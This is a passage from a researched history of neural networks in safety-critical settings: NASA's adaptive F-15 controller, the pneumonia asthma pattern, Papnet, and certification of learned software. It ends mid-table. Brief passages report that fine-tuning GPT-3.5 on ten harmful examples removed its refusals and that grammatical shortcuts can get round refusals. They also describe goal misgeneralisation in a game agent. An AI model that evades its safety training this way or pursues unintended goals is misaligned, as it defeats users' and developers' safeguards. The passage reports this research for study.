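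NASA then changed the software to allow larger failures, and Bosworth measured the stability margins. The phase margin is the extra lag, expressed as an angle, that would make the aircraft's response oscillate without settling. The gain margin here is the drop in control strength that would do the same. Dividing the phase margin by the frequency at which it applies gives the extra time delay the system could tolerate.

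| Canard multiplier | Phase margin: network off / on | Tolerable fall in control strength: off / on | Tolerable extra delay: off / on |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 47.3° / 47.1° | 46% / 52% | 0.24 s / 0.21 s |
| −1.0 | 41.3° / 47.3° | 30% / 53% | 0.24 s / 0.20 s |
| −1.25 | 27.6° / 41.3° | 25% / 41% | 0.21 s / 0.22 s |
| −1.5 | 17.4° / 46.3° | 18% / 44% | 0.15 s / 0.21 s |
| −1.75 | 12.4° / not flown | 7% / not flown | 0.12 s / not flown |

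This was the programme's best early result. Without the network, the aircraft came close to instability as the failure grew, whereas with it the margins hardly changed. For the two mildest failures, though, the network reduced the delay that the system could tolerate, because it had strengthened the control, and a faster-acting controller tolerates less delay.

The weights did not reliably settle. Bosworth calculated the margins with each weight held at its average during the test, and called this choice somewhat arbitrary. When the pilot repeated one test manoeuvre at a multiplier of −1.5, the weights moved further and one reached its limit. The aircraft then followed its commands more closely, but its response began to peak at a higher frequency, and further strengthening could have made the structure vibrate. The learning rule reduced the tracking error but contained no measure of stability,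 so it would have reacted to a shrinking margin only once oscillations had begun.

### Flying with a frozen tail surface

For the second failure, NASA froze the left half of the tail. The flight computer held this surface, called a stabilator, either at its normal position or 2 or 4 degrees away from it. A pull on the stick then produced half the usual pitching and more roll than pitch. The pilots gave these ratings for precise formation flying:

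| Position of frozen surface | Pilot A: network off / on | Pilot B: network off / on |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 / 3 | 4 / 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2° away | 3 / 2 | 3 / 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4° away | 3 / 3 | 3 / 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

The network gave little or no benefit by this measure, and for pilot B it sometimes made the aircraft much worse. The cause was pilot-induced oscillation, in which the aircraft responds late, the pilot corrects for a movement that is already reversing, and each correction adds to the next swing. But Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found that the network cut the unwanted roll by about 30% in one of pilot A's flights, and pilot A described the aircraft as less sluggish.

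The researchers traced the oscillations by fixing the weights recorded in flight in a mathematical model of the aircraft and changing one at a time. The main cause was a single weight that fed roll measurements into the pitch control. Setting it to zero corrected the strange roll response, but the weight also reduced the pitching caused by sideways stick movements, and that benefit was lost. Increasing a weight in the roll network from −0.15 to −0.50 would have corrected the roll response with no apparent drawback. The network had not made this change because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone, which was meant to prevent unnecessary learning, even while the aircraft was oscillating.

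The pilots were adapting too. Pilot A's rating of the aircraft with the frozen surface improved from 5 on the first flight to 3 on a later one, before anyone had switched on the network with this failure. The pilots had unconsciously learned to move the stick diagonally to cancel the roll. This made the aircraft easier to fly, but pitch and roll commands now rose and fell together, which gave the network less information for telling their effects apart. Their adaptation also makes the ratings hard to interpret. Bomben and colleagues suggested bringing in guest pilots who had no practice with the milder failures.

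The ratings came from two pilots and a handful of flights, too few for fine comparisons. More damagingly, the system's own engineers, Bomben and colleagues, wrote that it had needed significant tuning during design, much of it in the piloted simulator, and that this contradicted the promise of coping with unforeseen failures.

### The redesigned controller

In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues found a basic flaw in the choice of inputs. The old network used the feedback controller's output as part of an input, *B*, and both that output and the learning signal, *Z*, were computed from the same error. If *B* is roughly proportional to *Z*, the main term of the update law becomes proportional to −*Z*², which pushes the weight in the same direction whether the error is positive or negative. An oscillating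 error averages out to zero, but its square does not, so each swing strengthened the control. Because of the delay in the system, stronger control then made the next swing larger.

The new version used the pilot's filtered commands as inputs and left out the feedback output. It replaced the 23 separate dead zones with one for each direction of rotation, and learned yaw control from the aircraft's sideslip. It learned more slowly during violent manoeuvres, because it divided the adaptation gain by a number that grew with the size of the inputs. It also shrank every weight slightly at each step. If the shrinking factor were 0.999, for example, an unused weight would halve in about nine seconds. This design let old learning fade, which suits a controller that needs to describe the aircraft only as it is now.

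In rolls from side to side with the left surface frozen, the largest error in roll rate was about 14 degrees per second without a network, about the same or worse with the old network, and 7 with the new one. The average rating for precise formation flying was 4 without a network, 5 with the old one and 3 with the new one. Burken and colleagues cautioned that a definitive rating would need more data. The redesign clearly helped, but because NASA changed five things at once, the flights do not show how much each contributed. The engineers had also studied this failure closely before redesigning the controller for it, so the result is weak evidence about failures they had not seen.

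### How NASA tried to assure a moving target

In their 2002 guide, Mackall and colleagues concentrated on fixed networks. They covered one type of online-learning network, the dynamic cell structure, but said that their coverage of online learning was not comprehensive and that research was under way. For that network they recommended comparing different versions, inspecting graphs of the output, measuring how long adaptation takes and testing along the whole boundary between regions. They also listed the properties that make a Lyapunov function valid, so that a reviewer could check a stability proof. These checks are sensible, but they do not show what weights the network will learn in use.

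Learning software is hard to test because its output depends on everything it has received since it started. Jacklin and colleagues noted that it behaves identically if it starts from the same state and receives the same inputs. But even if each input could take only two values, ten seconds of flight at 80 updates a second would allow 2⁸⁰⁰, or about 10²⁴¹, different input histories. NASA therefore relied heavily on simulation and looked for good ways to choose which simulations to run. One tool changed the operating conditions step by step in whichever direction reduced stability fastest, so that it could find dangerous regions in few runs.

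*A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*, by Gupta and Schumann, describes another tool, which monitored the network while it learned. It used the Bayesian method for error bars to compute a band around the network's output that should contain the true value with 95% probability. In simulation, the band was narrow before a control surface jammed and widened sharply afterwards. In a run close to the limit of stability, the band became very wide and the output oscillated widely. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues found that in a simulated canard failure, the band narrowed again as the network adapted and stayed much narrower during the pilot's later commands.

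A wide band is a useful warning, but it is hard to act on. It appears just after the damage, when the pilot most needs help, and the alternative is a conventional controller designed for an undamaged aircraft. The band also measures only the uncertainty in the network's output, so an oscillation between pilot and aircraft can build up while the band is narrow.

Engineers also tried to make the learned behaviour readable. In *Rule Extraction from Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks Used in a Safety Critical Application* (2004), Darrah, Taylor and Skias turned the regions of a dynamic cell structure network into if-then rules that a person could compare with the system's intended behaviour. This kind of network is easier to translate than a multilayer perceptron because it already divides its inputs into regions. But the rules describe the network at one moment, and further learning can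 make them wrong, so they are more useful for examining a recorded state after a flight than for approving the next flight.

### In-flight learning and frozen models by 2026

Adaptive control survived, mostly in simpler forms. NASA moved its research to an F/A-18, and in *Design of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers* (2012), Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues described controllers with deliberately few adjustable parameters. In *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (2022), O'Connell, Shi and colleagues trained a deep network for a small drone on 12 minutes of flight data and then fixed its weights. In the air, the drone adjusts only the coefficients that combine the network's outputs, much as the F-15 adjusted its weighted sum.

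Larger learned controllers generally finish learning before take-off. The reinforcement learning software that flew a modified F-16 in mock dogfights in 2023 was trained in simulation, and its developers revised it between flights. As of 2024, European guidance on machine learning in aviation did not cover systems that learn in operation.

Developers of large language models also usually freeze the weights, test that version, release it and later replace it with another. This only partly avoids the problem of the 10²⁴¹ histories, because many assistants and agents now keep notes between tasks. If an agent records a mistaken conclusion and reads it back a week later, its behaviour has changed even though its weights have not. Testing the model alone will not reveal this.

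Research on continual learning, meaning training that adds new abilities without erasing old ones, still deals with the problem McCloskey and Cohen described. One well-known remedy comes from *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2017), by Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues. When the network learns a new task, training minimises

error on the new task + (*λ*/2) Σ *F*<sub>i</sub> (*w*<sub>i</sub> − *w*<sub>i,old</sub>)²,

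where *F*<sub>i</sub> estimates how much the old task depends on each weight and *λ* sets the strength of the protection. The F-15's update law pulled weights towards zero, whereas this rule pulls the important ones towards their old values. In the cruise and landing example, the landing correction depends only on *w*₁. With strong protection, training would leave *w*₁ at 1 and move *w*₂ from −1 to 0, which makes both corrections right. The method works less well when every weight matters to some earlier task.

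Language models that update themselves still forget. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues let a model write its own training material from new documents and then train on it. As the updates accumulated, the model got worse at answering questions about earlier documents. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found in *RL's Razor* (2025) that, for the same improvement on a new task, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than training on fixed example answers. The model forgot more when its answers on the new task had moved further from those it gave before training.

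A model that keeps learning can also lose some of its safety training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents, and it then complied with many requests it had previously refused. Training on ordinary, harmless data also weakened its refusals, though less. A developer who lets a model learn in use would therefore have to keep testing behaviour that the new examples do not cover, as data from a flight that has not yet landed does not cover the landing correction.

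## Learning the wrong pattern: lessons from medical networks

Freezing a network's weights stops it from losing what it has learned, but it may have learned the wrong thing. The reactor network that recognises a faulty pressure gauge passes its tests, but fails as soon as somebody replaces the gauge.

A pattern can also be real but wrong to act on. Hospital records may correctly show that a certain kind of patient seldom dies. If those patients survive because doctors treat them urgently, withholding treatment because of the low death rate will endanger them. The best-known example comes from a study of pneumonia.

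### The pneumonia study of 1997

In the mid-1990s a group based in Pittsburgh wanted to find out which pneumonia patients could safely stay at home, where treatment costs less and most people are more comfortable. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight ways of predicting which patients would die. The group had records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals, and clinical experts chose 46 variables, including age, temperature and whether the patient had asthma. The researchers trained each method on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352.

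One method was a multilayer perceptron with eight hidden units and about 600 weights. Others included logistic regression, a standard statistical method that works like a network with no hidden units, and a program that learned if-then rules. Since 89% of patients survived, a model could be 89% accurate by predicting survival for everyone. The researchers therefore counted the deaths among the patients each model rated safest.

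When each model picked about 30% of patients, fewer than 1.5% of those it picked had died. When the models picked anywhere from 10% to 60% of patients, all eight error rates were within one percentage point of each other. Confirming a difference between logistic regression and another method would have taken about 450,000 patients on average. The models differed much more in size. The network used all 46 variables, while one version of logistic regression needed only nine variables and ten numbers, few enough to calculate by hand.

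These results gave a hospital little reason to prefer the network. Cooper and colleagues also considered it a weakness that people could not easily see what a network had learned or give it medical knowledge missing from the data.

The data had a more serious limitation, which the researchers acknowledged. Every patient in the records had been in hospital, so the researchers had to assume that anyone with a very low risk of dying there would also have a very low risk at home. They could not ethically test this by sending patients home at random. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues had already described the rule-learning part of the project in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995). They labelled the predictions "low risk" and "high risk" instead of "home" and "hospital" because the program had learned to predict deaths among hospital patients.

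The inputs had a similar problem, because they were the most abnormal findings from a patient's first 48 hours in hospital, and a doctor deciding whether to admit the patient would not have all of them yet.

### The asthma rule

Rich Caruana, one of the 1997 authors, reported in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), written with Lou and colleagues, that the rule learner had found that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than others. Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, so hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

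Some made-up counts show how treatment can reverse the apparent risk:

| | With asthma | Without asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Intensive care | 900 patients, 45 deaths (5%) | 1,000 patients, 30 deaths (3%) |
| Ordinary care | 100 patients, 20 deaths (20%) | 9,000 patients, 1,080 deaths (12%) |
| All patients | 65 deaths (6.5%) | 1,110 deaths (11.1%) |

Asthma raises the risk of death by two-thirds under both ordinary and intensive care. Yet patients with asthma die much less often overall, because most of them get intensive care. A network that doesn't know which care each patient received will learn to predict a 6.5% risk of death for patients with asthma. This prediction is accurate and well calibrated, and a test on other patients from the same hospitals will confirm it. But if the hospitals then gave all 1,000 patients with asthma ordinary care, 200 would die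 instead of 65, and sending them home could be even worse.

More records of the same kind would not correct the error. Adding the type of care as an input would help only partly. The estimate for ordinary care would rest on 100 patients with asthma, and doctors probably chose ordinary care for them because their cases were mild.

The team knew several ways to remove the asthma pattern from the networks, such as retraining them without the asthma patients. According to Caruana and colleagues, the team still rejected the networks because nobody could tell what else they had learned. For example, if pregnant women also received especially aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The team chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the team could correct the error by changing one weight.

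### How well the story is documented

The 1997 paper confirms that asthma was one of the network's inputs, but it mentions neither an asthma rule nor a decision to reject neural networks. The 1995 paper doesn't print the rule either. These omissions are only weak evidence against the story, since the rule learner's models contained about 200 rules on average and the papers printed only a couple as examples.

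The pattern is well supported. Caruana and colleagues trained a new model on data from the same 14,199 patients, and it also learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. But the account of who noticed the rule and why the team rejected the networks is based on recollection two decades later.

The explanation is also less certain than it usually sounds. The 2015 paper presents the intensive care as a fact. In Caruana's later retelling, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), the doctors said that this was "probably" what happened, and that people with asthma probably also seek help sooner. Neither account gives figures for how hospitals treated these patients. Alternatively, doctors may have admitted people with asthma as a precaution, even when their pneumonia was mild. Fewer of them would then have died even with the same care as everyone else.

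The team seems to have given up very little accuracy for the sake of safety, at least on the dataset of 14,199 patients, although retellings often say that it gave up its most accurate model. Caruana and colleagues do report that networks were the most accurate as measured by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. On a different pneumonia dataset, the networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. On the 14,199 patients, Caruana and colleagues put the networks' lead at only about 0.02, and the table they cite for this has no score for a network. The 1997 paper found no reliable difference, though it tested a different kind of network and looked only at the patients each model rated safest.

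### Repairing the model

The model that Caruana and colleagues trained in 2015 was designed to be readable. It calculates the probability of death *p* from

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *β* + Σ *f*<sub>i</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>) + Σ *f*<sub>ij</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>, *x*<sub>j</sub>),

where *β* is a baseline, each *f*<sub>i</sub> is a curve for one variable and each *f*<sub>ij</sub> covers a pair of variables. A doctor can look at each curve and change it without disturbing the others. Suppose the baseline is −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk, and asthma contributes −0.5. The risk for an otherwise average patient with asthma is then 6%. Changing the contribution to 0 makes it 10%, and changing it to +0.5 makes it 15%.

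This model scored slightly higher than logistic regression (0.857 against 0.843), so it was readable without being less accurate. It also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk, patterns the original team had not noticed. The team's worry about undiscovered patterns was therefore reasonable.

However, nobody can determine the right value for the asthma term from the records alone. Setting it to 0 would mean that asthma makes no difference, which the doctors did not believe, so somebody has to choose a better value using other evidence. Caruana also advises against deleting asthma from the data, because a model could still partly infer it from related variables such as wheezing, and the error would then be harder to find.

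Whether the pattern is an error depends on how people use the model. Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting costs should use the low death rate, because it expects hospitals to keep treating asthma patients as they do now.

### The network that learned the weather

A more famous story about a network learning the wrong pattern is probably untrue. In a typical version, the US Army trains a network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network gets every test photograph right, but does no better than chance on a new set. Someone then notices that the photographs with tanks were all taken on cloudy days and the rest on sunny days, so the network has learned to recognise the weather.

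*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* is an online essay that collects more than twenty versions of the tank story. In some versions the tanks appear in sunshine, and in others under cloud. In Blay Whitby's version, the network recognised the angle of the shadows, because the photographer had photographed the tanks in the morning and the empty landscape after lunch. In Marvin Minsky's, a laboratory had developed two rolls of film differently. One person remembered hearing the story told about pigeons in 1984.

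None of the versions can be traced to a report of the experiment. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus told the story in a 1992 article, one of the earliest printed versions, and called it a "legend". Jeff Kaufman points out in his blog post *Detecting Tanks* that Hubert Dreyfus published almost the same passage in a book that year without the word "legend". By 1994 the computer scientist Fernando Pereira was asking on a mailing list whether the experiment had really happened.

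The tank story may have a basis in real work. In the early 1960s Laveen Kanal and a colleague built a layered classifier that looked for tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, and their method of preparing the photographs removed overall differences in brightness. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin later claimed to have started the story, in an email quoted in the online discussion *machine learning and unintended consequences*. He remembered that about fifty years earlier he had heard a talk about a tank-detecting network and then suggested that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. The essay's theory is that people repeated this suggestion until it was accepted as fact. That is plausible, but nobody has shown that the talk Fredkin heard was about Kanal's system.

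People have nevertheless long used the story as a warning. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, used it to argue that a system trained on examples may learn something other than what its developers meant, though he noted that the story might not be true. The AI Incident Database lists it as Incident 293 and includes *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* as a report.

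Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, had students photograph 54 classes of insects preserved in alcohol. The students worked through one box at a time, and each box held a single class. Different bubbles formed in the alcohol on different days, and the network learned to recognise the bubbles. The researchers discovered this by mapping which parts of each image influenced the network's answer. They could have prevented the problem by photographing the insects in random order.

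Some cases are harder to judge. The essay describes a skin cancer classifier that was more likely to call a growth malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because dermatologists tend to measure growths that worry them. Like the low death rate among patients with asthma, the ruler reflects a decision a doctor has already made. It is useful evidence when dermatologists take the photographs, but not when people photograph their own skin to decide whether to see a doctor.

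### Baxt's heart-attack network

William Baxt, an emergency doctor, trained a network to recognise heart attacks in patients with chest pain. *Use of an Artificial Neural Network for Data Analysis in Clinical Decision-Making* (Baxt, 1990) describes the records of 356 patients, 120 of whom had had a heart attack. Baxt trained the network on half of each group and tested it on the other half. It correctly identified 92% of the patients with heart attacks and 96% of those without. When he removed the patients whose heart attack was visible on an electrocardiogram, it recognised 80% of the remaining heart attacks, which is a fairer measure of how much it could help a doctor.

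A second test in 1991 compared the network with the doctors who treated the same 331 patients. Baxt reported that the network recognised 97.2% of heart attacks and the doctors 77.7%. The network was also right more often about patients who had not had one (96.2% against 84.7%). Baxt called for a larger test on new patients before anyone drew firm conclusions. Baxt, Shofer and colleagues (2002) found that the network recognised 121 of 128 heart attacks, even though an average of 5% of its input data was missing. They still described it as a "potential" aid to doctors after twelve years of strong results.

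### Papnet and the people who used it

Papnet, a commercial system for reading cervical smears, entered routine use. An automated microscope scanned each slide, and a neural network chose the 128 images most likely to show abnormal cells, but it never made a diagnosis. A cytologist, a specialist in examining cells, looked at these images on a screen and went back to the slide if anything seemed wrong.

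Farnsworth, Chambers and Goldschmidt (1996), in *Evaluation of the PAPNET system in a general pathology service*, used Papnet in a Sydney laboratory to recheck 54,658 smears that staff had read as normal. They reclassified 266 as abnormal, including 17 with high-grade changes, the kind most likely to lead to cancer. Biopsies confirmed 15 of the 17 and found high-grade changes in seven other women whose smears had looked less serious on the recheck. When the researchers used Papnet on 1,022 smears already known to be abnormal, the recheck caught both cancers and all 122 high-grade cases but passed 112 milder or uncertain ones as normal.

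Any second look will catch some mistakes, so the study does not show that Papnet was better than having another person check the slides. Timothy O'Leary's group compared the two methods on 5,478 smears. *Studies show mixed results for Papnet* reports that Papnet flagged 29% of the slides for further review and found only a few more abnormal smears than a manual recheck. *Screening with PapNet is better but cost benefit ratio questioned* puts the difference at one extra abnormal smear per 913 slides, or six in the whole study. At $50 a slide for Papnet and $3 for a manual recheck, each extra abnormal smear cost about $43,000 to find.

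Papnet looked more useful as a way to save time. *Assessment of automated primary screening on PAPNET of cervical smears* (Bosanquet, 1999) describes a British trial of 21,700 smears, in which cytologists using Papnet caught 82% of abnormal smears, against 83% with ordinary screening. With Papnet, they took 3.9 minutes per smear instead of 10.4 and were better at recognising normal smears.

However, the cytologist had less control in this trial than in Sydney. In Sydney, somebody had already examined the whole slide, so if the network left out an abnormal cell, the woman lost only a second chance of detection. When Papnet does the first screening, the cytologist may see only the 128 images and cannot correct for an abnormal cell missing from them.

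The US Food and Drug Administration approved Papnet in November 1995. According to CancerNetwork's *Automated Screening of Pap Smears Improves Accuracy*, the approval covered only quality control, as in Sydney. Beudamed, a database of medical devices, now lists the approval as withdrawn. Cost seems to have been a greater obstacle than accuracy. French, summarising a randomised trial from 2004, concluded that Papnet was as accurate as manual reading and that laboratories should choose between them on cost.

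Newer products still divide the work between people and software. Innolitics' *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI algorithm* describes a system in which people review slides with help from AI. Reviewers using it caught 81.5% of smears with high-grade changes or worse, compared with 74.0% by manual review, but raised slightly more false alarms.

### What critics said about the evaluations

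Critics at the time doubted that high scores on patient records meant much. Hart and Wyatt (1990), in *Evaluating Black-Boxes as Medical Decision Aids*, asked how to assess an aid whose reasoning doctors cannot inspect. Doctors can reject advice if they see that the reasons for it are bad, and a cytologist using Papnet could at least look at the suspicious cell. But a doctor given only "2% risk of death" has to rely on whoever tested the network.

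In *On the Misuses of Artificial Neural Networks for Prognostic and Diagnostic Classification in Oncology* (2000), Schwarzer, Vach and Schumacher warned that careless use of networks could produce implausible relationships between a patient's data and risk, and make error rates look lower than they were. They found no evidence that networks had yet brought real progress in the diagnosis or prognosis of cancer.

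Baxt's early figures show why such warnings were needed. Baxt tested the 1990 network on about 60 heart attacks. If it recognised 55 of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 97%. For the 1991 test, Baxt gave a 95% confidence interval of 97.2% to 97.5%, which is far too narrow. Even if all 331 patients had suffered heart attacks, chance would make the result uncertain by almost two percentage points in either direction.

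But better statistics would not have been enough. The pneumonia study had thousands of patients, a separate test set and a fair comparison with logistic regression, and its data still contained the asthma pattern. Finding such a problem takes either knowledge from outside the data or a test of what happens when doctors use the model. Cooper and colleagues suggested giving the model to a random half of the doctors and comparing the two groups' patient outcomes. This would have been a much better test, but an average over all patients can still hide harm to a small group.

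### Shortcuts and goals in current systems

Researchers now call many of these failures shortcut learning. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues popularised the term in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), using it for rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* suggests that such failures are not especially common or serious in modern image networks, but medical imaging gives reason to doubt this.

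In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network on X-rays from two hospital systems. Pneumonia was far more common in one system than in the other, and networks could identify which system an X-ray came from almost perfectly. Ranking patients' pneumonia risk by hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The trained network's AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems but only 0.815 on X-rays from a third.

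Language models take shortcuts too. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues found that models can associate a question's grammatical pattern with a topic, and sometimes rely on that pattern more than on the meaning of the words. A nonsense question built like "Where is Paris located?" may still get the answer "France". The researchers found the effect in several models, including GPT-4o, and showed it could be used to get round refusals. A test of ordinary questions would miss it, because grammar and meaning normally point to the same answer.

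Goal misgeneralisation is a related failure in systems that act. The system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its developers did not intend. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a program to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end. The reward had been correct throughout training, so this problem differs from a badly chosen reward.

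The pneumonia network predicted patients' risk of death and pursued no goal of its own, so it could harm patients only if doctors acted on its predictions. Most shortcuts may show up when researchers test a system on data from elsewhere, as Zech and colleagues did with a third hospital system, but this network's error might not. If hospitals everywhere treat patients with asthma urgently, records from a new hospital will show the same low death rate, and the prediction will look right until somebody uses it to send those patients home.

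## What assessors and regulators would accept

The Pittsburgh team could decide for itself not to use its pneumonia networks, but the maker of an aircraft or a ship's engine has to convince an outside assessor, who usually works from a standard written for ordinary software. Assessors want evidence that competent people built the program in a controlled way, checked one another's work and kept records. They also want tests showing that the program meets its specification. They require both because a careful team can still write a bad program, and testing alone cannot establish the very low failure rates that aircraft need.

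### The chain from requirement to code

The main standard for aircraft software in this period was DO-178B, which the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published in 1992. It grades software by the harm a failure could do.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Every condition in a decision, shown to change the outcome by itself |
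| B | Hazardous | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | Every statement in the code |
| D | Minor | No set share of the code |

Engineers divide the requirements for the aircraft into requirements for the software, and divide those again until a programmer can write code from them. They record the links between these levels so that a reviewer can trace every requirement down to the code that implements it, and trace the code back up to find any functions that nobody asked for.

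In Britain, Defence Standard 00-55 required developers of military software to write a safety case. A safety case is a reasoned argument, backed by objective evidence, that the software meets its safety requirements. Kurd and Kelly explain that the standard divided the supporting arguments into those based on analysis of the software and those based on tests.

A trained network breaks the chain near the bottom. Engineers can still write "sound the alarm when the reactor is overheating" and trace it up to the needs of the plant, but nobody derives the weights from that sentence or can justify a particular weight by pointing back to it. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) describes this break, in which the learned weights in effect become the lowest-level requirements. Upward links should expose unrequested functions, such as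 the network's recognition of the faulty pressure gauge, but the weights have no such links.

The tests also lose their meaning. Suppose a conventional alarm sounds if the temperature is above 200 °C and the pressure is above 10 bar. Level A requires three tests of that decision: both readings high, only the temperature high, and only the pressure high. The program that runs the reactor network is a loop that multiplies, adds and applies a curve, so a single input exercises all of it, whether the weights are good or bad. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer make this point about modern networks in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Units with two modes are a partial exception because they have a branch to test. But a few inputs may be enough to put each unit into both modes, which would leave nearly all combinations of modes untried.

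### The Aston and Lloyd's Register trial

In 1997 Nabney and colleagues proposed guidelines for assessing networks that classify or predict, which they estimated made up 70–80% of applications in process modelling, monitoring and control. The guidelines kept both of the usual grounds for acceptance and treated the training data as part of the program, so developers had to control the data as strictly as any other project document. Developers also had to record the random numbers that set the starting weights and divided the data, so that someone else could repeat the training. They had to train from several starting points, because training can stop at a poor solution, and to train simple models for comparison.

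The guidelines did not make specific methods compulsory, but Nabney and colleagues concluded that a safety-critical system should monitor for unfamiliar inputs while it runs. They suggested error bars as another check.

Working with software assessors from Lloyd's Register, they tried the guidelines on two systems. One was Questar, which Oxford University had developed with the company Oxford Instruments and which was already helping doctors diagnose sleep disorders. It read the electrical activity of a sleeping patient's brain and scored every second how awake the patient was. Questar took ten seconds to score one night's recording, while a specialist scoring by hand in 30-second stretches took about an hour.

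The assessors praised the developers for testing Questar on 7,200 samples, showing that its network beat linear models, and keeping scripts that could repeat every experiment. However, the developers had set performance targets only at the end of the project, after seeing the results, so the system could hardly have failed them. They had not asked doctors how much worse some mistakes were than others, which they would need to know to apply Chow's rule for referring cases. Nobody had studied how Questar would perform with another type of recorder.

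Questar also tended to classify unfamiliar data as wakefulness, and the product did not check for such data. If a loose electrode made 2% of an eight-hour recording unfamiliar, the results could show nearly ten minutes of waking that never happened. In a patient with a suspected sleep disorder, this could be mistaken for a symptom. The developers had tried error bars, but they did not generalise to new data.

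The second system was an early prototype for controlling car engines. Existing controllers look up the ignition timing and the amount of fuel in tables that divide each input into 16 bands, so a table with three inputs has 4,096 cells. Engineers measure the best setting for only some of the cells, and the controller interpolates between those. Aston researchers were developing a network to replace the interpolation. The assessors found that the project had not ranked its objectives, although performance, emissions, fuel economy and driveability conflict. Training minimises a single number, so somebody has to decide how much weight each objective gets. The developers had also assumed, without checking, that the noise was the same everywhere.

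Nabney and colleagues concluded that assessors should be able to check a well-built network about as effectively as they could check conventional software. They attributed the weak specifications and records to the technology being new and to academics' inexperience with commercial software. The trial shows that assessors could use the guidelines to find real faults, but it is much weaker evidence that a network which passed would be safe. One system was a diagnostic aid and the other a feasibility study, and Aston researchers had helped to build the second. The failure of Questar's error bars is also more serious than Nabney and colleagues allowed, because they were relying on such measures to reveal problems after the assessment was over.

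### Statistics or analysis

Statistical evidence suits a protective system that acts only occasionally. The international standard IEC 61508, which began to appear in 1998, sets bands for the chance that such a system fails when needed. Showing with 95% confidence that the chance is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent test cases without a failure. A developer might manage that for a reactor alarm, provided the test cases fairly represent future emergencies. That condition is the main difficulty, and Nabney and colleagues admitted that there were few useful tests for it.

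Kurd and Kelly argued in 2003 that high-risk uses need analysis as well as tests. Voting among several networks can improve performance and error bars can describe uncertainty, but in their view both leave the network a black box, so an assessor cannot be sure that the developers have found every hazard. They used Goal Structuring Notation, which draws an argument as a tree of goals, strategies and evidence, to set out what a safety case would have to establish. The top claim is that the network is acceptably safe for a specified function in a specified setting, and their four safety goals support it.

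| Goal | How a developer might argue it |
|---|---|
| The network computes the intended function, or a safe part of it | Analyse the units and weights, perhaps in a network divided into meaningful modules |
| Its behaviour stays predictable and repeatable as it learns | Put limits on what learning can change, or allow learning only during development |
| It tolerates inputs outside the specified set | Detect and suppress them, or make sure the outputs and weights stay in a safe state |
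| It does not create hazardous outputs | Monitor or limit the output |

Limiting the output is the most practical of these suggestions. A few lines of conventional code can stop a network from closing a valve above a certain pressure, so the assessor does not need to trust the network on that point. NASA's floating limiter did much the same for the F-15. But a limit would not help with the reactor alarm, because both of its outputs are permissible, and silence is dangerous only when the reactor is overheating, which is what the network is there to detect.

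The demand for analysis of the weights is harder to meet. Kurd and Kelly thought that studying only a network's inputs and outputs would not be enough. Yet the rules that Towell and Shavlik got by looking inside their DNA networks left out most of the networks' mistakes. Kurd and Kelly also said that constraints strong enough to support a safety argument might reduce the network's performance too much. They left the detailed supporting arguments to later work.

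The two positions overlap, because Nabney and colleagues also considered rules of thumb inadequate where the highest integrity is required. Good statistics and a working check for unfamiliar data would probably be enough for a diagnostic aid such as Questar. Kurd and Kelly seem right that test results are not enough for a brake controller, but in 2003 they could not offer developers a sufficient method.

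### What if people stop checking the adviser?

Many organisations avoided the problem by using the network only to advise a person, who made the decision. In 2001 Paulo Lisboa reviewed the industrial use of safety-related networks for the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. Kurd and Kelly, who call the review extensive, name medicine, industrial process control and defence as typical areas of use.

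An adviser's apparent safety depends on a person continuing to look for its mistakes, and people have little reason to keep checking an adviser that is usually right. Suppose that an operator who properly checks a recommendation notices 90% of errors.

| Errors in the advice | Recommendations checked | Errors that get through |
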